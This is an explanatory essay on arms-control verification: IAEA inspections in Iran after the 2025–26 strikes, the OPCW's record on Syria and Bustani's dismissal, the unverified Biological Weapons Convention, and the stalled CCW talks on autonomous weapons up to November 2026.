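Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. A few days earlier, inspectors had verified more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA. They were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. They had to cancel, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported.

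Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors returned to many undamaged facilities that autumn, but not to the bombed ones. Meanwhile, the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended came back into force. When the board passed another critical resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

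The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. AFP reported that nuclear sites were hit in this war too, but Reuters reported no major strikes on them since June 2025. The IAEA stopped all inspections in Iran that February. In June, the IAEA (2026) announced that it had resumed work only at Bushehr, an undamaged power station, and had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites. If inspectors returned to those sites, they could not rely on their earlier records and would have to find the material and work out whether any was missing.

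The agency's last figure for the missing stock is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the form that bombs need. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. Guidelines call for checking such material every month.

In June 2026 the board adopted the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution demanding access and a full inventory. On 9 September it finally sent the case to the Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) noted that one member could not vote because it had not paid its dues. Support for action against Iran changed little over these two years:

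| Board decision | For | Against | Abstained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024: censures Iran | 20 | 2 | 12 | USIP |
| June 2025: finds a violation | 19 | 3 | 11 | UN Geneva |
| November 2025: calls for full compliance | 19 | 3 | 12 | Arms Control Association |
| June 2026: demands access and an inventory | 21 | 3 | 10 | IAEA |
| September 2026: reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | ABC News |

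All five resolutions would have failed under a consensus rule. Majority voting let the board reach a judgment, but the case then went to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any new penalty. Both had opposed the referral and, in a joint statement with Iran, called it legally baseless. The Council met on 27 October, and Grossi again asked Iran for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic.

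In early November Iran told the agency that it remained committed to safeguards but could not discuss resuming them while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press. The agency tried a softer approach in its report of 13 November, acknowledging that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and suggesting "technical and gradual measures" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

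At the IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of threatened or damaged sites as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) from the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

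### Whether the agency has been partial

Iran's most serious accusation is that the agency helped to start the war. A week after the first strikes, foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baqaei told Grossi that he had made the agency "a partner to this unjust war of aggression", as quoted in TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief* (2025). Baqaei complained that Grossi had waited too long to say the agency had no evidence of a systematic effort to build a weapon. He called the earlier report "absolutely biased", according to Shafaq News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over “biased” reporting about nuclear program*.

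Grossi answered that it was "absolutely absurd" to treat a report as a green light for an attack. The National (2025) adds that days before the strikes he had told the board only that the agency could not determine whether Iran's programme was peaceful. This described a lack of evidence, and was fair given how little Iran had explained. Although the attack came soon after the vote, the finding probably did not cause it. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, said that he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, seven months before the vote. The finding may still have made the attack easier to justify.

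Iran has a better case on the failure to condemn the strikes. Grossi has said that an attack on any nuclear facility is unacceptable and that the agency has no "double or triple standards", but he states this as a general rule without condemning the United States or Israel. The board was more direct in other cases, condemning Israel by name in 1981 for bombing an Iraqi reactor under safeguards and deploring Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites in 2022. The difference seems to reflect which governments have enough votes on the board. A director general has some reason to leave condemnation to governments, since he must negotiate with every side, but to Iran the board and the inspectors look like one organisation. Grossi has dismissed this criticism as a "political reaction", according to Haberler's *UAEA Başkanı, İran'ın kendisine yönelttiği eleştirileri "siyasi bir tepki" olarak nitelendirdi*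 (2026).

Iran also fears that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. The agency's findings go to the board, where the United States has a seat, and Iran told members in November that it had no guarantee the findings wouldn't be used in further attacks. Nobody has shown publicly that inspectors' data guided the strikes of 2025. But the worry is reasonable after what happened to UNSCOM, and news agencies regularly obtain the IAEA's confidential reports.

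These complaints reflect a dispute about who broke the system. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, argued that nobody can bomb inspected plants and then hold the consequences against Iran, according to Citizen Digital's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. The board maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. Both have a point. The strikes explain much of the lost access to the bombed sites, but Iran had already failed for years to account for uranium at undeclared ones.

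Israel has accused the agency of the opposite bias. After the agency closed two of its disputes with Iran in 2023, Israeli officials spoke of "capitulation", and Grossi replied that the agency was "neutral", "impartial" and "technical", according to Al-Monitor (2023). A body can be unfair to each side in turn, so complaints from both do not prove that it is fair. The agency's decision to close some questions and keep others open is somewhat better evidence, because an agency working for Iran's enemies would have had little reason to close any.

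Even if the IAEA applies each country's agreement fairly, it also cannot correct the inequality between the agreements. Iran must account for all its uranium because it joined the NPT. Israel, which experts believe has nuclear weapons, never joined the treaty and so cannot be found in violation of it.

### The case for the agency

Defenders of the agency can point out that these three countries are exceptions. Almost all NPT members without nuclear weapons have safeguards agreements, and inspectors make around 3,000 visits a year, most of which never reach the news. Inspection can also help a country prove it is telling the truth. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The agency then checked the country's records and nuclear material, which helped persuade other governments that the bombs were gone.

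The agency has also learned from failure. The methods that exposed North Korea in 1992, such as sampling and the use of satellite images, were largely a response to the discovery the year before that it had missed Iraq's weapons programme, and the Additional Protocol made some of them routine. These reforms improved detection but not enforcement. Governments have not changed the NPT's exit clause since North Korea used it, or found a way round the Security Council veto, and the agency had no power to do either itself.

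The most impressive evidence is that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Membership of the NPT also seems to matter a great deal: of about 185 countries that joined as non-nuclear states, only North Korea now has the bomb, while three of the four UN members that never joined have it. (The fourth is South Sudan.)

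This comparison cannot show that inspection made the difference. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out largely because they wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. Many countries that joined did not want a bomb, could not afford one or relied on American protection. When South Korea and Taiwan explored weapons in the 1970s, American pressure did much to stop them.

Changes within a single country are more informative. Iraq left its declared reactor fuel alone for years and spent heavily on secret plants instead. It started a crash programme to use the fuel in a bomb only after invading Kuwait in 1990, and the Gulf War interrupted that work. Inspection seems to have protected the declared material while pushing Iraq's effort elsewhere, although the fuel would have been enough for only about one bomb anyway. In North Korea, the 1994 freeze stopped plutonium production at the monitored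 site for eight years, but the deal also included fuel oil and a promise of reactors, so the halt cannot be credited to inspection alone.

Iran is the clearest comparison, because close inspection continued for almost three years after the United States left the 2015 deal. Iran kept to the main limits while it expected relief from sanctions, and began to exceed them openly about a year after the American withdrawal. Inspection was not enough to hold Iran to the deal, but it let other governments know within days when Iran crossed a limit.

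## Chemical weapons inspectors and the biological weapons treaty that has none

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons allow a comparison between an agreement with inspectors and one without. Each bans a whole class of weapon for every member, great powers included, and almost all countries belong to both. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with about 500 staff. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a support office in Geneva with about four people, who prepare meetings and collect the forms members submit about their laboratories. The comparison is imperfect because biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical ones.

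### What the OPCW can do

Members must declare any chemical weapons they have and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit chemical companies, since many ingredients of nerve gas have civilian uses. If one member suspects another, it can request a "challenge inspection" at short notice anywhere in that country. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 member states vote against it within 12 hours.

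In more than 25 years, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so would risk embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, might reveal what its spies knew, and could expect a request in return.

The OPCW has done much better with weapons that governments admit to having. Eight countries together declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States, the last of the eight, in 2023, with OPCW inspectors verifying the work. No other inspectorate has overseen the elimination of so large a class of declared weapons. Most owners wanted to be rid of ageing, leaking shells, and other governments paid part of Russia's bill, which helped. Russia's declaration left out the Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018.

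### The removal of José Bustani

In May 2000 the OPCW's members unanimously gave its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a second term running until May 2005. By January 2002 the United States wanted him out. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that Washington accused Bustani of mismanaging money, trying to remove his deputy, and offering OPCW inspectors for the UN's work in Iraq despite members' objections. The organisation could carry out only 55% of the inspections planned for that year. Bustani blamed underfunding and an inadequate budget that, he said, the United States had imposed. The United States was also behind on its dues.

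In March an American motion asking Bustani to resign won 17 of the 28 votes it needed in the Executive Council, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The United States then called for a special conference of all members. The organisation's lawyer had already advised, in the OPCW's *Forwarding the Legal Adviser’s Opinion Presented for Information to the Director-General* (2002), that nobody could remove a director-general in mid-term. On 22 April 2002 the conference dismissed Bustani anyway, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. The required two-thirds majority excluded abstentions, so the votes of slightly less than half of the countries taking part were enough.

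Money probably influenced the result. The United States paid 22% of the budget and, according to an OPCW official, had hinted it would withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. In Parliament, the British government defended its vote by saying that Bustani had lost the confidence of many Council members. Bustani said he had been "too independent", and later said the real reason for his removal was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, because inspections there would have weakened the case for war. The American complaints show that Iraq was a source of friction, but not that it was decisive.

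Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. Its *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, set the dismissal aside. The judges found that the conference had given extremely vague reasons and had acted "at the insistent request of the United States". They did not rule on whether Bustani had managed the organisation well. They reasoned that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure only if members cannot end it whenever they like. They accepted that members might be able to dismiss a director-general for grave misconduct, but only after a hearing before an independent and impartial body.

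The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost salary and €50,000 in damages. He had not asked for his job back, and a successor had been in office for a year. Bustani had strong formal independence, but in practice it lasted only until the largest contributor turned against him.

### Who used gas in Syria

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and shipped them abroad, and the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that they were destroyed. The OPCW has also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared. But gas attacks continued, many of them with chlorine, which Syria was allowed to keep for purposes such as treating water.

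OPCW fact-finders could say whether an attack had involved gas but had no mandate to say who was responsible. In August 2015 the UN Security Council therefore created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to name the perpetrators. Russia, Syria's ally, supported it. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others.

Russia's support ended over a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. On 24 October, days before the investigators' report on the attack was due, Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records. Russia left open the possibility of changing its mind once it had seen the report. The report blamed Syria, and in mid-November Russia vetoed two more extensions, one for only 30 days, according to Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End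 Syria CW Probe*. Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun, which was a real weakness but a reason to improve the investigation rather than end it.

Supporters of the investigation then moved the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special conference voted by 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to let OPCW staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* lists China, India, Iran and South Africa among the states that voted no with Russia. Russia argued that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that attribution was part of that power. Iran said the treaty gave OPCW staff no such role.

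Russia confused attribution with enforcement, since naming a culprit does not coerce anyone. Iran's objection is harder to dismiss, because the treaty does not explicitly give the staff this task. Opponents wanted members to amend the treaty first. But a single vote against an amendment defeats it, so Syria could have blocked any investigation of itself.

The new power was also narrow. Fernando Arias, the director-general at the time, said in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) that members would never have agreed in 2018 to let his staff name perpetrators in every country. Outside Syria, the staff can give technical help to a government that requests it for its own investigation. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, for example, the OPCW identified the poison as a Novichok-type agent but did not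 say who had used it.

The OPCW's attribution team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in its first report, in April 2020. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare all its remaining weapons and settle 19 open questions about its earlier declaration. Syria did neither. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office, the first such penalty in the organisation's history (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). The OPCW could do little more on its own. It cannot expel a member (Syria Direct), and although it can refer grave cases to the UN, Russia could have vetoed any sanctions there.

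### The dispute over Douma

The most bitter argument about the OPCW's impartiality followed the attack on Douma, a town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The attack killed 43 civilians, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town. If the inspectors had found no gas attack, they would have embarrassed three of the organisation's most powerful members.

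In March 2019 the fact-finders reported that the weapon had probably been chlorine. Within months critics had leaked documents showing that some inspectors disagreed. Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, had concluded that the two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would mean that rebels had staged the scene. Another inspector complained that managers had removed doubts from an early draft, including about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. Bustani sided with the critics. Russia invited him to address the Security Council in October 2020, but Western members blocked him.

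An inquiry ordered by the OPCW concluded that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding team and that the other inspector had left before most of the analysis took place. The OPCW (2023) later announced that the attribution team, after two years on the case, had found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders on two residential buildings. "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for international fact-finding, though a criminal court would require stronger proof. Russia and Syria called the team illegal and did not cooperate with it, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*.

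After rebels overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024, two doctors and a nurse who had treated the wounded said that his government had forced them to give investigators false testimony (Abou Rahal, 2024, *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*). Their accounts remove some of the support for the staging theory but do not address Henderson's engineering argument. The attribution team addressed that argument by commissioning its own studies of how the cylinders had landed.

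The evidence now clearly favours the OPCW's finding. But the organisation made itself easier to attack by leaving Henderson's analysis out of the 2019 report. It could have published his case and explained why it rejected it, instead of having to defend itself against a leak.

### Syria since the fall of Assad

Syria's new government has let inspectors see what the previous government hid. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Abdulghany recounts in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* that the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July, on a proposal with 67 sponsors. The conference of members had made this possible the previous November, but stated in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that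 its decision set no precedent.

In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in November, again under OPCW verification, Shatta reported for the state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

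These finds show that the inspectors were right to keep questioning Syria's declaration. The inspectors had known for years that it was incomplete, but they could do little while Assad was in power, and they found the weapons only after the government changed.

### What majority voting gained and cost

The main votes on Syria, together with the one on Bustani, show how much depended on the voting rule.

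| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, April 2002: dismiss Bustani | 48 | 7 | 43 | Passed | Brugger |
| Security Council, October 2017: extend the joint investigation | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed | United Nations |
| Security Council, November 2017: extend it by 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Vetoed | United Nations |
| OPCW, June 2018: let staff attribute attacks in Syria | 82 | 24 | 26 | Passed | McLeish |
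| OPCW, November 2018: adopt the budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 | Passed | McLeish |
| OPCW, April 2021: suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Passed | Quinn and Masterson |

Excluding abstentions, 85% of Security Council members voted in October 2017 to continue the investigation, but it ended. In June 2018, a smaller share of voting OPCW members, 77%, supported reviving it, and it went ahead. Attribution in Syria therefore survived because the decision moved to a different forum, not because support had grown.

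The damage appeared within months. OPCW budgets usually passed by consensus, but in November 2018 Russia and its allies forced the first vote on one, according to The Moscow Times (2018). Russia later told the Security Council that the suspension of Syria had broken a long practice of consensus, according to the United Nations. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. In November 2025 China complained that members now talk less and call votes by default, China Daily (2025) reported.

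Waiting for unanimity probably would not have preserved much, though. The Security Council had created the joint investigation unanimously, and Russia still rejected its findings once the investigators blamed an ally. The consensus of July 2026 also suggests that the damage was not permanent, although by then the government Russia had been protecting was gone.

The bigger drawback of majority rule is that anyone who can assemble a majority can use it. Majority voting saved attribution in 2018, but the United States had also used it to remove Bustani. It protects better against a single obstructive member than against a rich one with many allies.

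### The Soviet germ programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, partly because its founders thought germs had little military value. If a member suspects cheating, it can consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any response.

The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and drug factories that worked with the army on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The programme came to light mainly through defectors, the first in 1989, and Russia's president admitted its existence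 in 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure to detect the programme to the treaty's lack of verification and reliance on self-reporting.

Inspectors would probably have had some success. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw far more equipment than civilian research required, including chambers for testing explosions. But the defector had told them where to look, and their hosts had an innocent explanation for almost everything. Russia has never opened its military laboratories to foreign visitors.

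### Why the United States rejected inspections

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add verification to the treaty. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random and investigated suspicious sites and outbreaks. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said that no redrafting could fix it.

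One objection was that inspections could expose trade secrets. A drug company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe or a method of growing it, and an inspector could learn a lot from one swab. Chemical companies had similar worries in the 1980s, but their trade associations helped design the OPCW's inspections, which let companies cover equipment and limit what inspectors sample. British practice visits in the 1990s suggested that such inspections could work in drug plants too, but American drug companies were not persuaded.

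The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence work. A laboratory that tests vaccines against anthrax has to keep anthrax, and an enemy who saw a list of its projects would learn which germs the country could not yet stop. Most governments did not know the extent of this work until September 2001, when *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts, to see how easily terrorists could do it, and had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials called the projects defensive. If Russia had run the same projects, American officials would probably have suspected a weapons programme, so the revelations also supported the case for inspections.

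The last objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. A government could leave a secret laboratory off its declaration, or clean up before a visit, and a clean report would give false reassurance. Inspections could be both too weak and too intrusive, because an honest company would admit inspectors and risk exposing its secrets, while a cheat would not declare the site at all. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating more expensive and riskier. They had a point, since a large programme like the Soviet one would have had to maintain a consistent false story across many sites and thousands of staff.

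Iran, China and others had also resisted parts of the text, and the American refusal meant they never had to accept or reject it. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, one refusal was enough to end the talks. The remaining countries could have signed a treaty without the United States, but they did not try, and such a treaty would not have covered the world's largest biotechnology industry.

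Members returned to the subject only in December 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the treaty and gave it until the end of 2025. Two years later the group nearly reached consensus on creating modest bodies for scientific advice and technical cooperation. Members disagreed about whether verification required a new binding agreement, which Russia and China favoured and the United States had long resisted. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system, without explaining how it would work. The treaty still had no inspectors at the start of 2026. The working group can only recommend measures, so all members would still have to approve any inspection system. Their next review conference is due by 2027.

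### Whether germs are too small and too civilian to inspect

American doubts about detection had a sound physical basis. Nuclear safeguards depend on bookkeeping, and similar accounts are useful for chemical weapons because an arsenal requires tonnes of agent. They are almost useless for living things, which multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour and never runs out of food will have about 280 trillion descendants after a day. An inspector who confirms that a laboratory still has every vial it declared has therefore learned little about how much it could produce or has already produced.

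The equipment is little more revealing, because the same steel tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. The treaty also permits work on dangerous germs for peaceful purposes. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a laboratory's staff intend, which is the difficulty the atomic planners of 1946 wanted to avoid.

Technical differences only partly explain why the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not. Some chemical weapons are also hard to control. Chlorine is cheap and has almost entirely civilian uses, and the OPCW could not keep it out of Syrian bombs, though it could investigate afterwards. Politics and timing also mattered. Governments concluded the chemical treaty in 1992, just after the Cold War, with the chemical industry's support. The biological protocol was ready nine years later, when the drug industry opposed it and a new American administration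 was wary of arms control treaties.

Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can find a biological weapons programme. UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched the country in the 1990s, learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed a tiny fraction of that, and officials could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. It did not admit until August that it had put them into bombs and warheads, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected.

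So accounting can work for biology if inspectors track the medium used to grow the germs. But UNSCOM had exceptional powers and years to use them, and it was inspecting a country with hardly any biotechnology industry. In a country with dozens of vaccine plants, an order for 39 tonnes of growth medium would be ordinary.

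## The talks on autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The consensus rule that blocked the protocol on biological inspections also governs the talks on autonomous weapons. The talks began in 2014 and are the longest-running international attempt to agree on rules for a single use of AI. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to the UN definition that the legal news service Jurist cites. One example would be a drone that flies to an area and attacks whatever its software recognises as a tank.

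Accounts differ on how common such weapons are. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls them "already a reality" and says they are spreading fast. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armies have so far used drones able to strike on their own in only a few instances.

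### The convention and its expert group

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to ban or limit weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its restrictions are in five protocols that members join separately. These cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The CCW has 128 states parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. It is attractive as a forum mainly because the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons already belong to it.

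The convention has no inspectorate or court. Members meet once a year and hold a larger review conference every five years. Between meetings, a Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work. Any member can take part in the group, and despite its name, the delegates speak for their governments rather than as independent specialists. The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, can propose wording but cannot impose it. So when members disagree about a fact or a point of law, nobody in the process can give an impartial ruling.

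The consensus rule has not always prevented agreement. In 1995 members banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. The ban covered only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could still use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Members tightened the rules on mines in 1996, and a 2003 protocol deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions. The CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

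### From informal meetings to a draft text

Members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then created the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's first session, planned for August 2017, did not take place until that November because some members had not paid their dues.

In 2019 members endorsed 11 guiding principles. The most important are that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Another is that the technology should not be treated as if it were human. The principles are not binding, and they leave open the hardest question, whether a human must approve each strike to be "responsible" or can merely switch on a weapon that then searches for targets for hours.

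After that, progress slowed. At the 2021 review conference, many members wanted to negotiate a treaty, but others, including the United States, Russia and India, were opposed. In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia held up the expert group's agenda, and delegates had to talk informally for much of the session. The November 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* explains that the Ugandan diplomat who presided had accepted the nomination on the understanding that the meeting would be short. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

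Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, took up the subject. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to call for urgent action on autonomous weapons and to ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a third resolution, which looked ahead to negotiations. Russia voted no each time. The United States supported the first two resolutions but opposed the third. None of the resolutions was binding, so a country could vote yes without accepting any limit on its own weapons.

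In 2023 the expert group had received a new task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument that would be, according to a United Nations record. The group had three years, its first mandate of that length, as the chair pointed out in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

Negotiators spent much of their time arguing over a few words. In September 2025 the chair's draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target without intervention, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a long dispute over the word "identify". By March 2026 the draft covered systems that "identify, select and engage" targets and required "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. If a weapon must do all three things to count as autonomous,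 an army might avoid the rules by having a person identify the targets and letting the machine select and engage them.

Support for negotiations grew as the draft took shape. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready, including 66 members of the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs at the first session of 2026.

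The chair told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. American and Russian officials had already removed safeguards on ethics and oversight from the draft, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). NV was relaying a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

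### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what to do with this draft. On 22 October a group of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, had called for a strict mandate to negotiate, under which the experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the states resisting any timetable for binding rules, as the Guardian reported and Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarised.

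The first dispute was about who could speak. The CCW has long let observers such as the EU address its meetings. The day before the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda on Monday and that the quarrel over observers disrupted the opening. Under a consensus rule, a procedural objection like this lets a state use up time the other side needs without having to defend a position on the weapons themselves.

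Once substantive talks began, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's midweek count, which includes states that were only open to negotiating. If all 98 were members of the CCW, they made up 77% of its membership. A majority of about that size was enough at the OPCW in 2018 to let its staff name the culprits in Syria, but under the consensus rule in Geneva it could only continue the talks.

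The most detailed account of the following days is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules. It shows the text getting weaker as the deadline approached:

| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
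| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

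Delegates were unsure what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If so, the majority's decision to give up a binding protocol did not address Russia's objection, and the majority still had to give up the word "negotiate".

The conference ended on 21 November and gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that the group will then recommend whether members should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Because the draft needs consensus, any member can block it, or later block its adoption as law.

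Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In den Bosch had already said in March that governments would realistically miss that deadline.

### Whether existing law is enough

States agree that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Those laws forbid attacks on civilians and attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. They also require commanders to take precautions before they strike. States disagree about whether weapons that choose their own targets need additional rules.

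Russia maintains that autonomous weapons don't require new rules. The existing rules apply whatever the technology, so a commander who uses a machine that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian is already breaking them. A new treaty might therefore add little for armies that obey the law, and it would not stop those that ignore it. In a 2024 paper, Russia also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Any government that expects to face faster weapons than its own would take that point seriously.

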